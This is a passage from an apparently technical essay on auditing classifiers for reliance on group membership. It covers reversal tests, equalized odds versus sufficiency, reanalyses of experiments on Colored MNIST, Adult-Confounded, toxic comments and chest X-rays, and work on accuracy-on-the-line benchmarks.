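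Extra populations on the same line still help check the assumption that P(X | Y, G) is fixed. If it is fixed, accuracy plotted against a must form a straight line, apart from sampling error. A clear bend would mean that accuracy within at least one cell has changed.

### How a single reversed test misleads

The table compares seven classifiers on the running example's two populations. Some use features other than T, but the four cells have the same shares as before.

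| Classifier | Receives the group column | TPR and FPR in group 1 | TPR and FPR in group 0 | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal T only | No | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Flag group 1 | Yes | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Flag group 0 | Yes | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 10% | 90% |
| Better test for group 1 | Yes | 90%, 10% | 60%, 40% | 75% | 75% |
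| Separate thresholds | Yes | 84%, 16% | 84%, 16% | 84% | 84% |
| One threshold | No | 93%, 31% | 69%, 7% | 91% | 72% |
| Detector of visible disease | No | 90%, 30% | 60%, 10% | 87.5% | 67.5% |

The rule that flags group 0 uses only group membership, yet it becomes far more accurate after the reversal. A large rise in accuracy is therefore as much a warning sign as a large drop, and an auditor who looks only for drops would miss this rule. No one would deploy it on the training population, but a developer who overcorrects for group could produce a milder version.

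The fourth classifier applies a test that is right 90% of the time to group 1 and one that is right 60% of the time to group 0. Its true positive rate is 30 points higher in group 1 and its false positive rate is 30 points lower, so the two gaps cancel in the reversal formula. Accuracy is 75% in both populations, the same as for the signal-only rule. A test population in which group 0 makes up 90% of both the positive and the negative people would expose the problem, because accuracy there falls to 63%. Across the whole family of populations, accuracy ranges from 60% to 90%.

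The earlier classifier used the group column to choose a different test for each group, yet its error rates were equal. A classifier that uses one test with a different threshold for each group can also have equal error rates. Suppose a blood test gives readings that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In group 0, the average reading is 0 for healthy people and 2 for sick people. In group 1, both averages are one unit higher. If the threshold is 1 for group 0 and 2 for group 1, a person with a reading of 1.5 is flagged in group 0 but not in group 1. In each group, the classifier detects 84% of sick people and wrongly flags 16% of healthy people. Its accuracy is therefore 84% in every population of the family, so no test based on accuracy could reveal that it uses the group column.

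*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) explains that equalized odds allows a prediction to depend on group only through the outcome. This describes the distribution of predictions, but the calculation that produces them can depend on group in other ways, as the blood test shows.

If a developer deletes the group column and applies a threshold of 1.5 to everyone, accuracy is 91% in training but falls to 72% after the reversal. Training accuracy is high because the higher readings in group 1 make the classifier flag more people in the group where most people are sick. Whether this counts as using group membership depends on what the auditor means by "ignores group". The classifier never receives the group column, but its decisions depend on group if belonging to group 1 causes a person's reading to be higher.

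In the last row, accuracy falls by 20 points even though group does not influence the decisions. Suppose a disease has the same visible signs in everyone and the classifier looks only for those signs. Sick patients from group 1 tend to arrive at the hospital later, when the signs are clearer, so the classifier catches 90% of them but only 60% of the sick patients from group 0. Healthy patients from group 1 are also more likely to have a harmless condition that looks similar, so they get more false alarms. Patients with the same image would still get the same decision in either group. If these differences come only from which patients the hospital sees, changing a patient's group would not change the image or the decision.

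The signal-only rule is stable because sick people have the same distribution of T in both groups, and so do healthy people. Pfohl and colleagues call it presentation shift when P(X | Y) differs between groups. Without presentation shift, any model that doesn't receive the group column satisfies separation, whatever its accuracy. If there is presentation shift, even the best such model may have unequal error rates, and its accuracy may then change when the link between group and outcome does.

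A change in the overall base rate can also change accuracy. If a classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, it is right for 80% of people when half of them are positive, but for only 72% when a tenth are. Veitch and colleagues, like Makar and D'Amour, therefore consider only populations with the same P(Y). Makar and D'Amour note that reweighting the loss could relax this restriction. For accuracy, an auditor can reweight every test population so that positive and negative people have the same total weights as in training. The signal-only rule doesn't need this correction, because it happens to be right equally often for positive and negative people.

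### Why a stable accuracy is no evidence of group sufficiency

The reversal test compares error rates, so it does not show whether a score means the same thing in both groups, which group sufficiency requires. In the running example's training population, the score from T alone passes the test but has a sufficiency gap of 0.30, while the score from group alone fails as badly as possible but has a gap of zero. Failing isn't evidence of sufficiency either, because the detector of visible disease also fails, and its positive predictive value in training is 96% in group 1 and 40% in group 0.

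A classifier that passes in the strongest sense, with constant accuracy throughout the family, must have equal error rates. By the earlier impossibility result, its decisions violate sufficiency in every population where the groups' base rates differ, unless those decisions are perfect.

This is consistent with the match that Creager and colleagues found between invariance and sufficiency, because that match holds only when the environments are the groups themselves. A reversal test instead compares two populations that each contain both groups.

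An auditor interested in sufficiency has to test for it separately. Pfohl and colleagues propose comparing a model's performance in one group with its performance in the whole population, after reweighting the population to match the group's distribution of scores. Any remaining difference is evidence against sufficiency. Matching the distribution of outcomes instead of scores tests for separation.

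### When a result supports a conclusion

A change in accuracy can support the conclusion that a classifier uses more than the legitimate signs of the outcome. If those signs have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, any classifier that uses only them has the same error rates in both groups. Its accuracy then stays the same if nothing else that affects accuracy changes. Under these conditions, a clear change means that the classifier also uses something linked to group, such as the group column or a proxy for it.

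Stable accuracy across enough populations supports the conclusion that the error rates are equal. It can't show that the classifier ignores group membership, as the example of separate thresholds demonstrates. To show that, the auditor also needs evidence about how the classifier makes its decisions, for example from changing the value in the group column.

| Condition | Needed to interpret | Counterexample |
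|---|---|---|
| P(X \| Y, G) is the same in every test population | A change or a stable result | A new scanner makes T less reliable |
| The signs of the outcome have the same distribution in both groups, given the outcome | A change | The detector of visible disease falls from 87.5% to 67.5% |
| The overall base rate is the same, or the auditor corrects for it | A change or a stable result | A classifier with equal error rates falls from 80% to 72% |
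| At least three populations, not all on one line | A stable result | The better test for group 1 stays at 75% |
| The data contain enough people in every cell | A change or a stable result | No positive people from group 0 |
| The recorded outcomes are accurate | A change or a stable result | Doctors overlook sick people in group 0 |
| Nobody used the test results to choose the classifier | A stable or high accuracy | The rule that flags group 0 scores 90% |

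The first condition can fail for reasons unrelated to group. If a new hospital's scanner produces blurrier images and T is right for only 65% of people there, the signal-only rule loses 10 points of accuracy. Comparing the four cell accuracies between the two hospitals would reveal the cause, because all four would fall by the same amount. If only the link between group and outcome had changed, the cell accuracies would stay the same and only their weights would change.

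Makar and D'Amour assume that every combination of group and outcome that might appear in a test population also appears in training. Otherwise a model can't learn how to treat that combination. An auditor who has no data on a combination also can't predict the result of a reversal. Suppose the auditor has no data on positive people from group 0, who make up 45% of the reversed population. If a classifier is right for 75% of people in each of the other combinations, its accuracy after the reversal could be anywhere from 41% to 86%.

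Small cells cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose an auditor reweights a test set of 1,000 people from the training population to imitate the reversed population. The two cells that make up 90% of the reversed population contain only about 50 people each in the test set. For a classifier with 75% accuracy, reweighting increases the 95% margin of error from about 2.7 percentage points to 7.6. An observed drop of 5 points could then easily be due to chance, and the test could miss a real drop of that size.

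Errors in the recorded outcomes can make a rule that ignores group membership look as if it uses it. Suppose doctors overlook 40% of sick people in group 0 and record them as healthy, but make no mistakes in group 1. The overlooked people make up 2% of the training population and 18% of the reversed one. The signal-only rule correctly flags three quarters of them, but these decisions count as mistakes when compared with the records. The rule's measured accuracy therefore falls from 74% in the training population to 66% in the reversed one, although its true accuracy is 75% in both.

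The last condition matters because a test stops being independent evidence once a developer uses it to choose a model. Tan and colleagues warn that selecting a model on the test distribution often makes its performance look better than it would be in real use. With a reversed population, this selection can also favor a bad rule. Of the sixteen rules in the running example, the most accurate after the reversal is the one that flags everyone in group 0, which ignores the signal. Choosing the rule whose accuracy changes least is no safer, because the two rules that follow the signal in one group and contradict it in the other also meet that criterion.

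## Experiments that reverse the link between group and label

The experiments that established the reversal test for demographic groups were published between 2020 and 2022 and covered incomes, online comments and chest X-rays. The researchers generally took a high or stable result after the reversal as a sign that a model was not relying on group membership, but the published figures often support only a weaker conclusion.

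### Coloured digits, where the right answer is known

Colored MNIST is a good place to start because we know how accurate a classifier can be without using colour. Shape agrees with the label for 75% of all images, while colour agrees for 85% in training and only 10% in the test. Creager and colleagues report these average accuracies over ten runs:

| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after reversal |
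|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 85.0% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary training | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Environment inference | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| Learning from failure | 15.0% | 90.0% |

Learning from failure has the best score in the last column, but evidently because it learned the opposite of colour. The method trains two models together and gives the second one extra weight on examples that the first gets wrong. If the first model relies on colour, those are mostly images whose colour disagrees with the label, so the second model can learn to contradict colour. The method's scores of 15% in training and 90% after the reversal are almost exactly what a rule that always contradicts colour would get. The result also depended on a single setting. The default value produced the anti-colour classifier,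 while a value near zero gave 96.6% in training and 30.6% after the reversal.

The anti-colour classifier is recognisable from its very poor training accuracy and from its 90% test accuracy, which is well above the 75% limit for shape. That limit is unknown for real data.

We can also estimate how much each model depends on colour. The share of images whose colour agrees with the label falls by 75 percentage points, so dividing a model's drop in accuracy by 0.75 gives the difference between its accuracy on images where the two agree and on images where they don't. The difference is about 97 points for ordinary training and 7 points for IRM. The greyscale model gets no colour information, yet the same calculation gives 4 points, probably because the model fits new images slightly less well. So IRM seems to have depended little on colour.

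That success depends heavily on how researchers choose the training settings. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) reports that IRM classified only 10% of the reversed images correctly when the settings were chosen using held-out data from the training environments, as is standard, and 51% when they were chosen using data from the reversed environment.

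Two versions of Salaudeen and Koyejo's own method reached 51% and 53% without such help, and between 55% and 60% on the other two environments. The researchers take the small variation as evidence that the method uses information that holds in all three. But a classifier that gives every image the same answer would also score about 50% in each. Each version's three figures also come from three different models, because the researchers trained a new one for each held-out environment, so they aren't evidence that any single model was stable.

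### Adult-Confounded

Creager and colleagues built Adult-Confounded to test whether a classifier uses subgroup membership to predict income. They divided the people in the Adult data into four subgroups by sex and by whether they were black. In the original training data, the share earning more than $50,000 ranged from 31% of non-black men to 6% of black women. They resampled people so that 94% of the men and 6% of the women in each racial category earned more than $50,000 in the training data, and they swapped the two figures in the test data. They kept the sizes of the subgroups unchanged.

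Black and non-black people of the same sex have the same rate of high income in these data, so race alone does not predict income. The audit actually reverses the link between income and sex. A rule that predicts a high income for every man and no woman would be right 94% of the time in training and 6% after the reversal.

The first three rows of the table give Creager and colleagues' main results. The last three come from a separate experiment in which they removed parts of their method. The final column is the average of the two accuracies. Adversarial reweighting trains a second model to find examples on which the first does badly, and gives those examples more weight.

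| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after reversal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.7% | 31.1% | 61.9% |
| Adversarial reweighting | 72.1% | 61.3% | 66.7% |
| Environment inference | 69.7% | 78.8% | 74.3% |
| Environment inference, repeated | 68.7% | 79.8% | 74.3% |
| The same without the invariance penalty | 78.6% | 69.2% | 73.9% |
| IRM with random environments | 94.7% | 17.6% | 56.2% |

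Creager and colleagues conclude that environment inference produced a model that does not rely on subgroup membership. However, the model's accuracy rose by 9 points after the reversal, and a rise can also indicate reliance on group membership, as it does for the anti-colour classifier.

A change in the overall base rate could also explain a rise in accuracy after the reversal. Men make up about two thirds of the Adult data, so reversing the link lowers the share of people with high incomes from about 65% in training to 35%. A model that recognizes low incomes better than high ones will therefore become more accurate even if it treats men and women alike. A rule that predicts a low income for everybody would be right for 65% of people after the reversal, more than adversarial reweighting gets right.

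If the model from environment inference had the same error rates for both sexes, its two accuracies would imply a true positive rate of about 59% and a false positive rate of about 10%. But very different classifiers would produce the same accuracies. Here are three, where "flag" means predicting a high income:

| Hypothetical classifier | High earners it flags | Low earners it flags | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after reversal |
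|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates for both sexes | 59% of men, 59% of women | 10% of men, 10% of women | 70% | 79% |
| Flags women more readily | 66% of men, 75% of women | 18% of men, 25% of women | 70% | 79% |
| Flags men more readily | 54% of men, 40% of women | 1% of men, 0% of women | 70% | 79% |

We therefore can't tell from the published accuracies whether the model favours men, favours women or treats them equally, but they do rule out a very strong reliance on the pattern in the training data. A model that is right for 78.8% of people after the reversal can wrongly flag at most about 34% of low-earning men, whereas the rule based only on sex flags all of them.

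If a model's error rates are the same for men and women, a 29-point change in the base rate can change its accuracy by at most 29 points. Ordinary training lost 62 points, so its error rates must differ greatly between men and women. Adversarial reweighting lost 11 points, which equal error rates could explain if the model predicted high income for 85% of high earners and 52% of low earners. The audit therefore shows that ordinary training depends on sex, but it doesn't settle whether either of the other methods does.

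Creager and colleagues knew each person's sex and income, so they could have reported accuracy separately for high and low earners of each sex. Those figures would have shown how much the error rates differed, though a difference would not have proved that the model used sex.

### What the averages add

The average in the last column of the results is a fairer way to compare the methods. If we mix equal numbers of people from the training and reversed populations, half of each sex has a high income, so sex no longer predicts income. A model's accuracy on that mixture is the average of its two accuracies, apart from any advantage it has on people it saw in training. On this average, environment inference beats ordinary training by about 12 points and adversarial reweighting by about 8, which is good evidence that it found more useful information about income than they did.

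Creager and colleagues also tested their method without the invariance penalty, so that it only gave the two inferred environments equal weight in training. Accuracy after the reversal fell from 79.8% to 69.2%, and they conclude that the penalty is necessary for the best performance. But the model without the penalty was 10 points more accurate in training, so the two models have almost the same average accuracy across training and the reversal. If both models had equal error rates for men and women, the penalty would have lowered the true positive rate from about 90% to 55% and the false positive rate from about 42% to 7%. That change raises accuracy in a population with few high earners, but it doesn't show that the model depends less on sex. The choice of environments affected the average much more. It was only 56.2% when Creager and colleagues assigned people to environments at random.

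The way they chose the settings makes this problem worse. They tried 20 random settings for each method, tested each on the reversed data and kept the best. They acknowledge that this makes every result too optimistic, but argue that the ranking of the methods is still meaningful because each had the same number of tries. However, this procedure favours models that rarely predict a high income. An equal number of tries does not guarantee a fair ranking if one method's settings can push it further in that direction than another's.

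### Whether the winning model could also be group-sufficient

Creager and colleagues also claim that, on Adult-Confounded, environment inference came closer to group sufficiency than adversarial reweighting did. They base this on plots of how often people with a given score have high incomes. On the reversed data, the scores from environment inference matched these frequencies better overall. On the training data, its curves for the four subgroups were closer together, though still noisy.

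Taken strictly, the two claims can't both be true. If ignoring sex means satisfying separation, then by the earlier argument from Bayes' rule, the odds of a high income at any given score differ between men and women by the same factor as their prior odds. The prior odds are 94 to 6 for men and 6 to 94 for women, so they differ by a factor of about 245. For the hypothetical classifier with equal error rates, 99% of the men it flags in training have high incomes, but only 27% of the women do.

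The conflict remains because other features cannot explain the difference in income between the sexes in the resampled data. If a non-black man and a non-black woman had features that gave them the same odds of a high income in the original data, the resampling multiplies his odds by about 35 and roughly halves hers, so his odds become about 68 times hers. A model can account for that difference only by using information about sex.

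Good calibration on the reversed data as a whole doesn't support the second claim either, because a score can be calibrated overall and still be far from sufficient, as the score from T alone is in the running example.

Training across the inferred environments makes the model less likely to satisfy sufficiency across the sexes. If the reference model relies on sex, environment inference tends to put high-income men and low-income women, who fit the training pattern, in one environment and low-income men and high-income women in the other. A score that means the same thing in both environments must therefore ignore sex, so it can't mean the same thing for men and women.

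Weaker versions of the claims are compatible. The model could depend less on sex than an ordinarily trained one and have a smaller sufficiency gap than one trained with adversarial reweighting, particularly since it seems more informative about income. But it can't come close to meeting both requirements. Parikh and colleagues found the same tension in their experiments on Adult. Class-conditional invariance brought the groups' error rates closer together but widened the gap in positive predictive value from 0.18 to 0.40.

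### Toxic comments about demographic groups

A slightly earlier experiment avoided the problem of the changing base rate. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments on news articles. Annotators had marked which demographic groups each comment was about. In the full data, about 28% of comments about black people were toxic, compared with 11% of all comments, so a classifier might learn to treat any mention of black people as a sign of toxicity.

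Adragna and colleagues studied four identities separately. They counted identity and toxicity as agreeing when a comment was both toxic and about the group, or neither. For each identity, they built two training environments with 80% and 90% agreement, and a test environment that reversed the link, with only 10% agreement. In every environment, half the comments were toxic and half were about the group. The table compares ordinary training with IRM. The gap is the average of the differences in false positive and false negative rates between comments about the group and other comments, measured in the test environment.

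| Group | Ordinary training: before, after | IRM: before, after | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3%, 48.2% | 80.6%, 58.1% | 49.6 points | 29.8 points |
| Muslim | 84.7%, 48.6% | 81.1%, 57.0% | 48.8 points | 32.5 points |
| LGBTQ | 84.4%, 55.7% | 78.7%, 60.5% | 38.2 points | 23.6 points |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0%, 63.0% | 80.3%, 62.5% | 26.9 points | 25.0 points |

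These figures let us check the accuracy formula against a real experiment. Agreement between identity and toxicity falls from an average of 85% to 10%, so if both error rates differ in the expected direction, the drop in accuracy should be 0.75 times the gap. For comments about black people, accuracy fell by 37.1 points under ordinary training, which implies a gap of 49.5 points, and the measured gap was 49.6. The other seven calculations also come within 1.3 points of the measured gap. When the base rate is fixed and the comments come from the same pool, the drop in accuracy is a good measure of unequal error rates.

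By that measure, IRM helped with three of the four identities but was far from ignoring any of them. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier unaffected by the reversed link could reach about 80% on the test data, whereas IRM reached at most 62.5%.

They also tested more directly what the models used, by adding a column showing whether each comment was about the group. On the reversed data, the accuracy of ordinary training fell by a further 12 points on average, while IRM's fell by about 3. Since the rest of the input stayed the same, this suggests that IRM made less use of the column.

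A model that ignores identity may still have a poor reason for its predictions. Adragna and colleagues suspected that IRM was relying on the length of comments. To check, they represented each word in a comment as a list of numbers, then either added or averaged the lists. Unlike an average, a sum grows with the number of words. With sums, IRM was right for 80.0% of comments before the reversal and 62.3% after it. With averages, it was right for 50% in both cases.

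Length is therefore a plausible explanation, although averaging also makes the numbers much smaller, which could have interfered with training. Length doesn't cause toxicity, and it might not predict toxicity on a site with a strict word limit.

Adragna and colleagues chose from 50 settings for each method, partly by accuracy on the reversed data. They did this because, they report, Arjovsky and colleagues had also used the test environment to choose settings. IRM's advantage may therefore be smaller when nobody knows in advance how the link will change.

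### Chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour tested their theory of risk invariance on X-rays without using the reversed data to choose their models. From CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, they kept 21,232 studies that showed either pneumonia or no abnormality. They left out many of the healthy women, so that 90% of the training patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. Overall, 30% of patients had pneumonia, including about 79% of the women and fewer than 5% of the men.

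The six test populations had the same overall share of pneumonia, but both 90% figures were set to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95%. Makar and D'Amour measured performance by AUROC, which, unlike accuracy, does not depend on a threshold.

AUROC is based on pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and reversing the link between group and label changes the mix of pairs. In a population like the training one, 81% of the pairs are a sick woman and a healthy man, while at the opposite extreme, 81% are a sick man and a healthy woman. A model that adds a fixed amount to every woman's score ranks more of the first kind of pair correctly and fewer of the second.

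Makar and D'Amour compared ordinary training with three penalties on differences between the representations of men and women:

| Training method | What the penalty compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No comparison | Best on the training population, but deteriorated quickly as the link weakened and reversed |
| Conditional penalty | Men and women with the same diagnosis | Less dependent on sex than ordinary training, but still somewhat dependent |
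| Weighted penalty | Men and women after reweighting to make sex and pneumonia unrelated | Worse than the first two on the training population, but better on the populations least like it |
| Unweighted penalty | All men and all women | Depended on sex in the opposite direction |

The unweighted penalty, which encourages scores to be independent of sex, produced a medical counterpart to the anti-colour classifier. Most of the women in the training data were sick and most of the men were healthy, so the model could make its scores independent of sex only by giving women lower scores than men with similar signs of disease. A developer who tested only for a drop in performance after the reversal would have missed this problem.

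The conditional penalty targets separation directly, so in theory it should have worked well, but it had too little data at each training step. Each step used 64 images, and on average only about two showed a man with pneumonia. Comparing so few men with all the sick women gives a very unreliable estimate of the difference between the sexes. The weighted penalty compares all the men with all the women, but gives each man with pneumonia a weight of 6.6 to compensate for how few there are. Makar and D'Amour found that its estimates agreed better between the training and test data. They warn that it can also become unstable if a combination of sex and diagnosis is so rare that its weight becomes extreme.

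Across the four methods, models with more stable losses also had smaller differences between the sexes in average score among patients with the same diagnosis. Stability did not go together with independence, since the unweighted penalty came closer to independence than the weighted one but had a less stable loss. Both findings agree with the theory, though four methods on one dataset are a small sample. The link between stable losses and similar scores also follows partly from algebra, because all the test populations reweight the same four kinds of patient.

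This is the most convincing of the early experiments because it kept the overall base rate fixed, used several test populations, and chose settings using data that resembled the training population. Makar and D'Amour discarded settings under which the penalty was still clearly above zero on validation data, then chose the one with the lowest loss from the rest. But even a constant AUROC across all six populations would not prove that a model works equally well for both sexes. Pairs of women and pairs of men appear in equal proportions in each population, so better performance within one sex could offset worse performance within the other.

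### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies use comparisons that the early experiments lacked, such as a model trained on balanced data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) trains one model on data in which a sensitive attribute predicts the label and another on balanced data. It compares their accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of attribute and label, using a balanced test set. If one combination is simply harder to classify, both models should do badly on it, so a large difference between the models is better evidence of a shortcut than low accuracy in one model. A model trained on balanced data would have given Creager and colleagues an equivalent of the greyscale classifier for Adult-Confounded.

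Another approach is to build a known amount of bias into a model and check whether an audit can measure it. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) does this for chest X-rays by adding 0.5, 1 or 2 to the log odds of disease for every female patient. Adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The researchers also train models on data from which they have removed 80%, 90% or 95% of the sick men and healthy women. The main test sets contain 5,180 and 28,189 X-ray studies, with equal numbers of men and women and the same prevalence of disease in both sexes and in three age groups. Because the researchers know which model is more biased, they can check whether a measure of bias ranks the models correctly.

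*Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) addresses the harder problem of distinguishing a demographic shortcut from real signs of disease that happen to be related to demographics. It erases demographic information from a medical model's representation and measures how much worse the model becomes at detecting disease. It then repeats the measurement on pairs of patients, one sick and one healthy, who have the same sex and differ in age by at most two years, so age and sex barely help to tell which patient is sick. If erasure no longer lowers performance on these pairs, the model was probably using the demographic information as a shortcut. If performance still falls, the erased information overlapped with real signs of disease. The study also subtracts the drop in performance from erasing randomly shuffled demographic labels, since any erasure might damage the representation a little.

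Language models make it possible to change the group directly. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to rewrite a text so that only the group changes, for example by altering the names and pronouns in a biography, and another model to classify each version. The paper, which Makar coauthored, makes causal assumptions close to those of the X-ray study. Under these assumptions, changing the group shifts the log odds of the prediction by the same amount for every text. In the running example, moving a person from group 0 to group 1 adds log 81 to the log odds, whatever the signal. An auditor can estimate this shift without the true outcomes that a reversal test requires.

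Matton and colleagues also average the predictions for the different versions to remove the influence of group. They prove that averaging with fixed weights ranks cases in the same order as the best invariant score but generally gives the wrong probabilities. This is why a plain average gave 0.61 for a positive signal in the running example instead of the correct 0.75. The right weights are the probabilities that someone with a given signal belongs to each group. For a positive signal these are 0.7 and 0.3, which gives 0.7 × 0.964 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The weights depend on the training data, which users of a language model usually can't see, so Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probabilities that the model assigns to the rewritten texts. If their checks suggest that the estimates are unreliable, they use equal weights instead. Across six language models and two collections of texts,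 this procedure did better than other corrections that require no retraining, and in many cases it came close to retraining on balanced data.

Generated images allow a similar test of medical models, provided the generator changes only what it should. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) checks generated images against real ones. For changes of scanner in chest X-rays, predicted and actual changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional test, which alters image sharpness. Changes in patients' recorded sex were harder to imitate. In 83% of cases, the generated images correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall.

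## What accuracy on naturally shifted data can and cannot show

A constructed reversal changes only the link between group and outcome. When a model moves to a new hospital, region or year, however, the patients, equipment, record-keeping and base rates may all change at once, so a drop in accuracy has many possible causes. Stable accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a spurious feature may predict the outcome just as well in the new setting as in the old one.

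Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a collection of lung images in which patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tubes will do well at any hospital whose images include many treated patients. Its accuracy will fall only where most patients have not yet been treated and so still need the diagnosis.

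### Accuracy on the line

A common way to study robustness is to train many models on one source of data and test them on another. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found that models that do better on the first source usually also do better on the second. This held for everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife, and across different model designs and amounts of training data. The relationship was weaker in some cases, including tissue slides from different hospitals.

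Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, write the pattern as a condition on every model f:

|Φ⁻¹(accuracy of f on the original distribution) − a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy of f on the new one)| ≤ ε.

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, so accuracies of 50%, 84% and 98% become roughly 0, 1 and 2. If a is positive and ε is small compared with the differences between models, the models lie close to a rising line.

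Many researchers have found this reassuring. If models commonly relied on features that help on the original data and hurt elsewhere, the best models on the original data should do badly on the new data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) offered further reassurance. It compared nine training methods on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training performed as well as the best methods then available, so methods designed to find invariant features seemed to offer little benefit.

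### How strong a shift has to be

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a benchmark with a rising line is unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious features, because its shift doesn't make those features harmful. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that the rising line disappears when these conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by some of the same researchers, describes such a condition in words: the correlation between the spurious features and the outcome must reverse, or the features must become noisy enough.

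The running example shows why a milder shift doesn't work. Suppose models follow group membership for a randomly chosen share w of people and the signal T for the rest. Their accuracy is 75 + 15w percent in the training population, where group and outcome agree for 90% of people. At a new hospital where group and outcome agree for 80%, their accuracy is 75 + 5w percent. Models that rely more on group are more accurate in both places, so plotting one accuracy against the other gives a rising line, and the best model in both places ignores T completely. The line slopes downward only if agreement at the new hospital falls below 75%, the reliability of T.

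Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, give a similar example for regression. They generate the outcome as

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is a stable feature, r is a list of unstable ones, and s is the strength of the link between r and the outcome. They train with s = 1. A model that uses all the features then beats a model that uses only x on new data with s = 1, but loses to it when s = −1.

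If x and r are independent and average zero, the average squared error, excluding noise, is (s − 1)² · V for the model that uses everything and s² · V for the model that uses only x, where V is the variance of b·r. The first error is smaller whenever s is above one half, so the model that uses everything is more accurate as long as the unstable link keeps more than half its strength.

Machlanski and colleagues use this to explain a result by Nastl and Hardt (2024), who found that models given every feature did better in new domains than models given only the causes of the outcome. In the datasets with the largest differences, many of the non-causal features had nearly the same relationship to the outcome everywhere, while several of the supposed causes did not. In data on income, the supposed causes whose relationship to the outcome changed considerably included race and place of birth. A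 model that relied on the other features would therefore have looked robust, whether or not those features would stay reliable elsewhere.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the leading benchmarks they examined. They list the few datasets without it and suggest looking for events that disrupt old correlations, such as a pandemic. Ordinary training may succeed because invariant methods fail to find invariant features, as the earlier problems with IRM suggest. This finding offers another explanation, which is that the benchmarks may give no advantage to a method that does find them.

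However, whether the line rises also depends on which models the researchers compare, so a rising line does not prove that a benchmark is too mild. If every model uses only T, and some detect it more accurately than others, their accuracies will rise together even under a complete reversal. The argument works only if the models differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature.

### Failures that an average conceals

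Even when models with higher accuracy on the original data are also more accurate on the new data overall, they may be less accurate on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues look for such parts with a method called OODSelect. They train hundreds or thousands of models and record which new examples each one gets right. An optimization procedure then selects a subset of a given size to minimize the correlation between accuracy on that subset and accuracy on the original data. To check that the result holds for other models, they measure the correlation again with models that weren't used in the search.

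The table gives the largest subset they found for each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Task | Models trained | Size of subset | Share of the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any finding or none | 1,800 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | 710 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Tumour or normal tissue | 944 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | Objects in photographs | 4,200 | 800 | 30% |
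| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Tumour or normal tissue | 944 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife | 2,980 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Objects in different artistic styles | 2,804 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the models were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 across all the new images but −0.60 in the selected 77%. The share of images with no finding was almost the same in the subset as in the full set (39% and 38%), so a change in the base rate can't explain the difference. The subset did contain more patients with certain conditions affecting the lining of the lungs (68% against 61%), and its mix of sexes and races also differed.

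The researchers attribute the negative correlations to spurious features. Randomly chosen subsets keep the positive correlation, while the examples that models most often get wrong have a correlation near zero. The researchers take the second result as evidence that OODSelect isn't just finding difficult or mislabelled examples.

That check does not rule out mislabelling. If almost every model gets an example wrong, accuracy on it hardly varies between models, so the correlation will be weak whatever the cause. But better models can also disagree with wrong labels more often. Suppose every model classifies 90% of a subset correctly, and the other 10% is mislabelled. Better models give the right answer for more of the mislabelled images and are marked wrong, so accuracy on the subset falls as models improve, even without a spurious feature. The unusual mix of conditions in the X-ray subset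 suggests that it has some medical structure, but the labels could also be less reliable for those conditions.

An auditor should also be careful with large pretrained models. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models without further training, the correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because such a model might have seen both sets of images in training, or neither.

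### When label errors turn the line downward

Mistakes in the training labels can produce a downward slope in another way. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. The models that did better on the original distribution also did better on the new one when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on the new one when many were.

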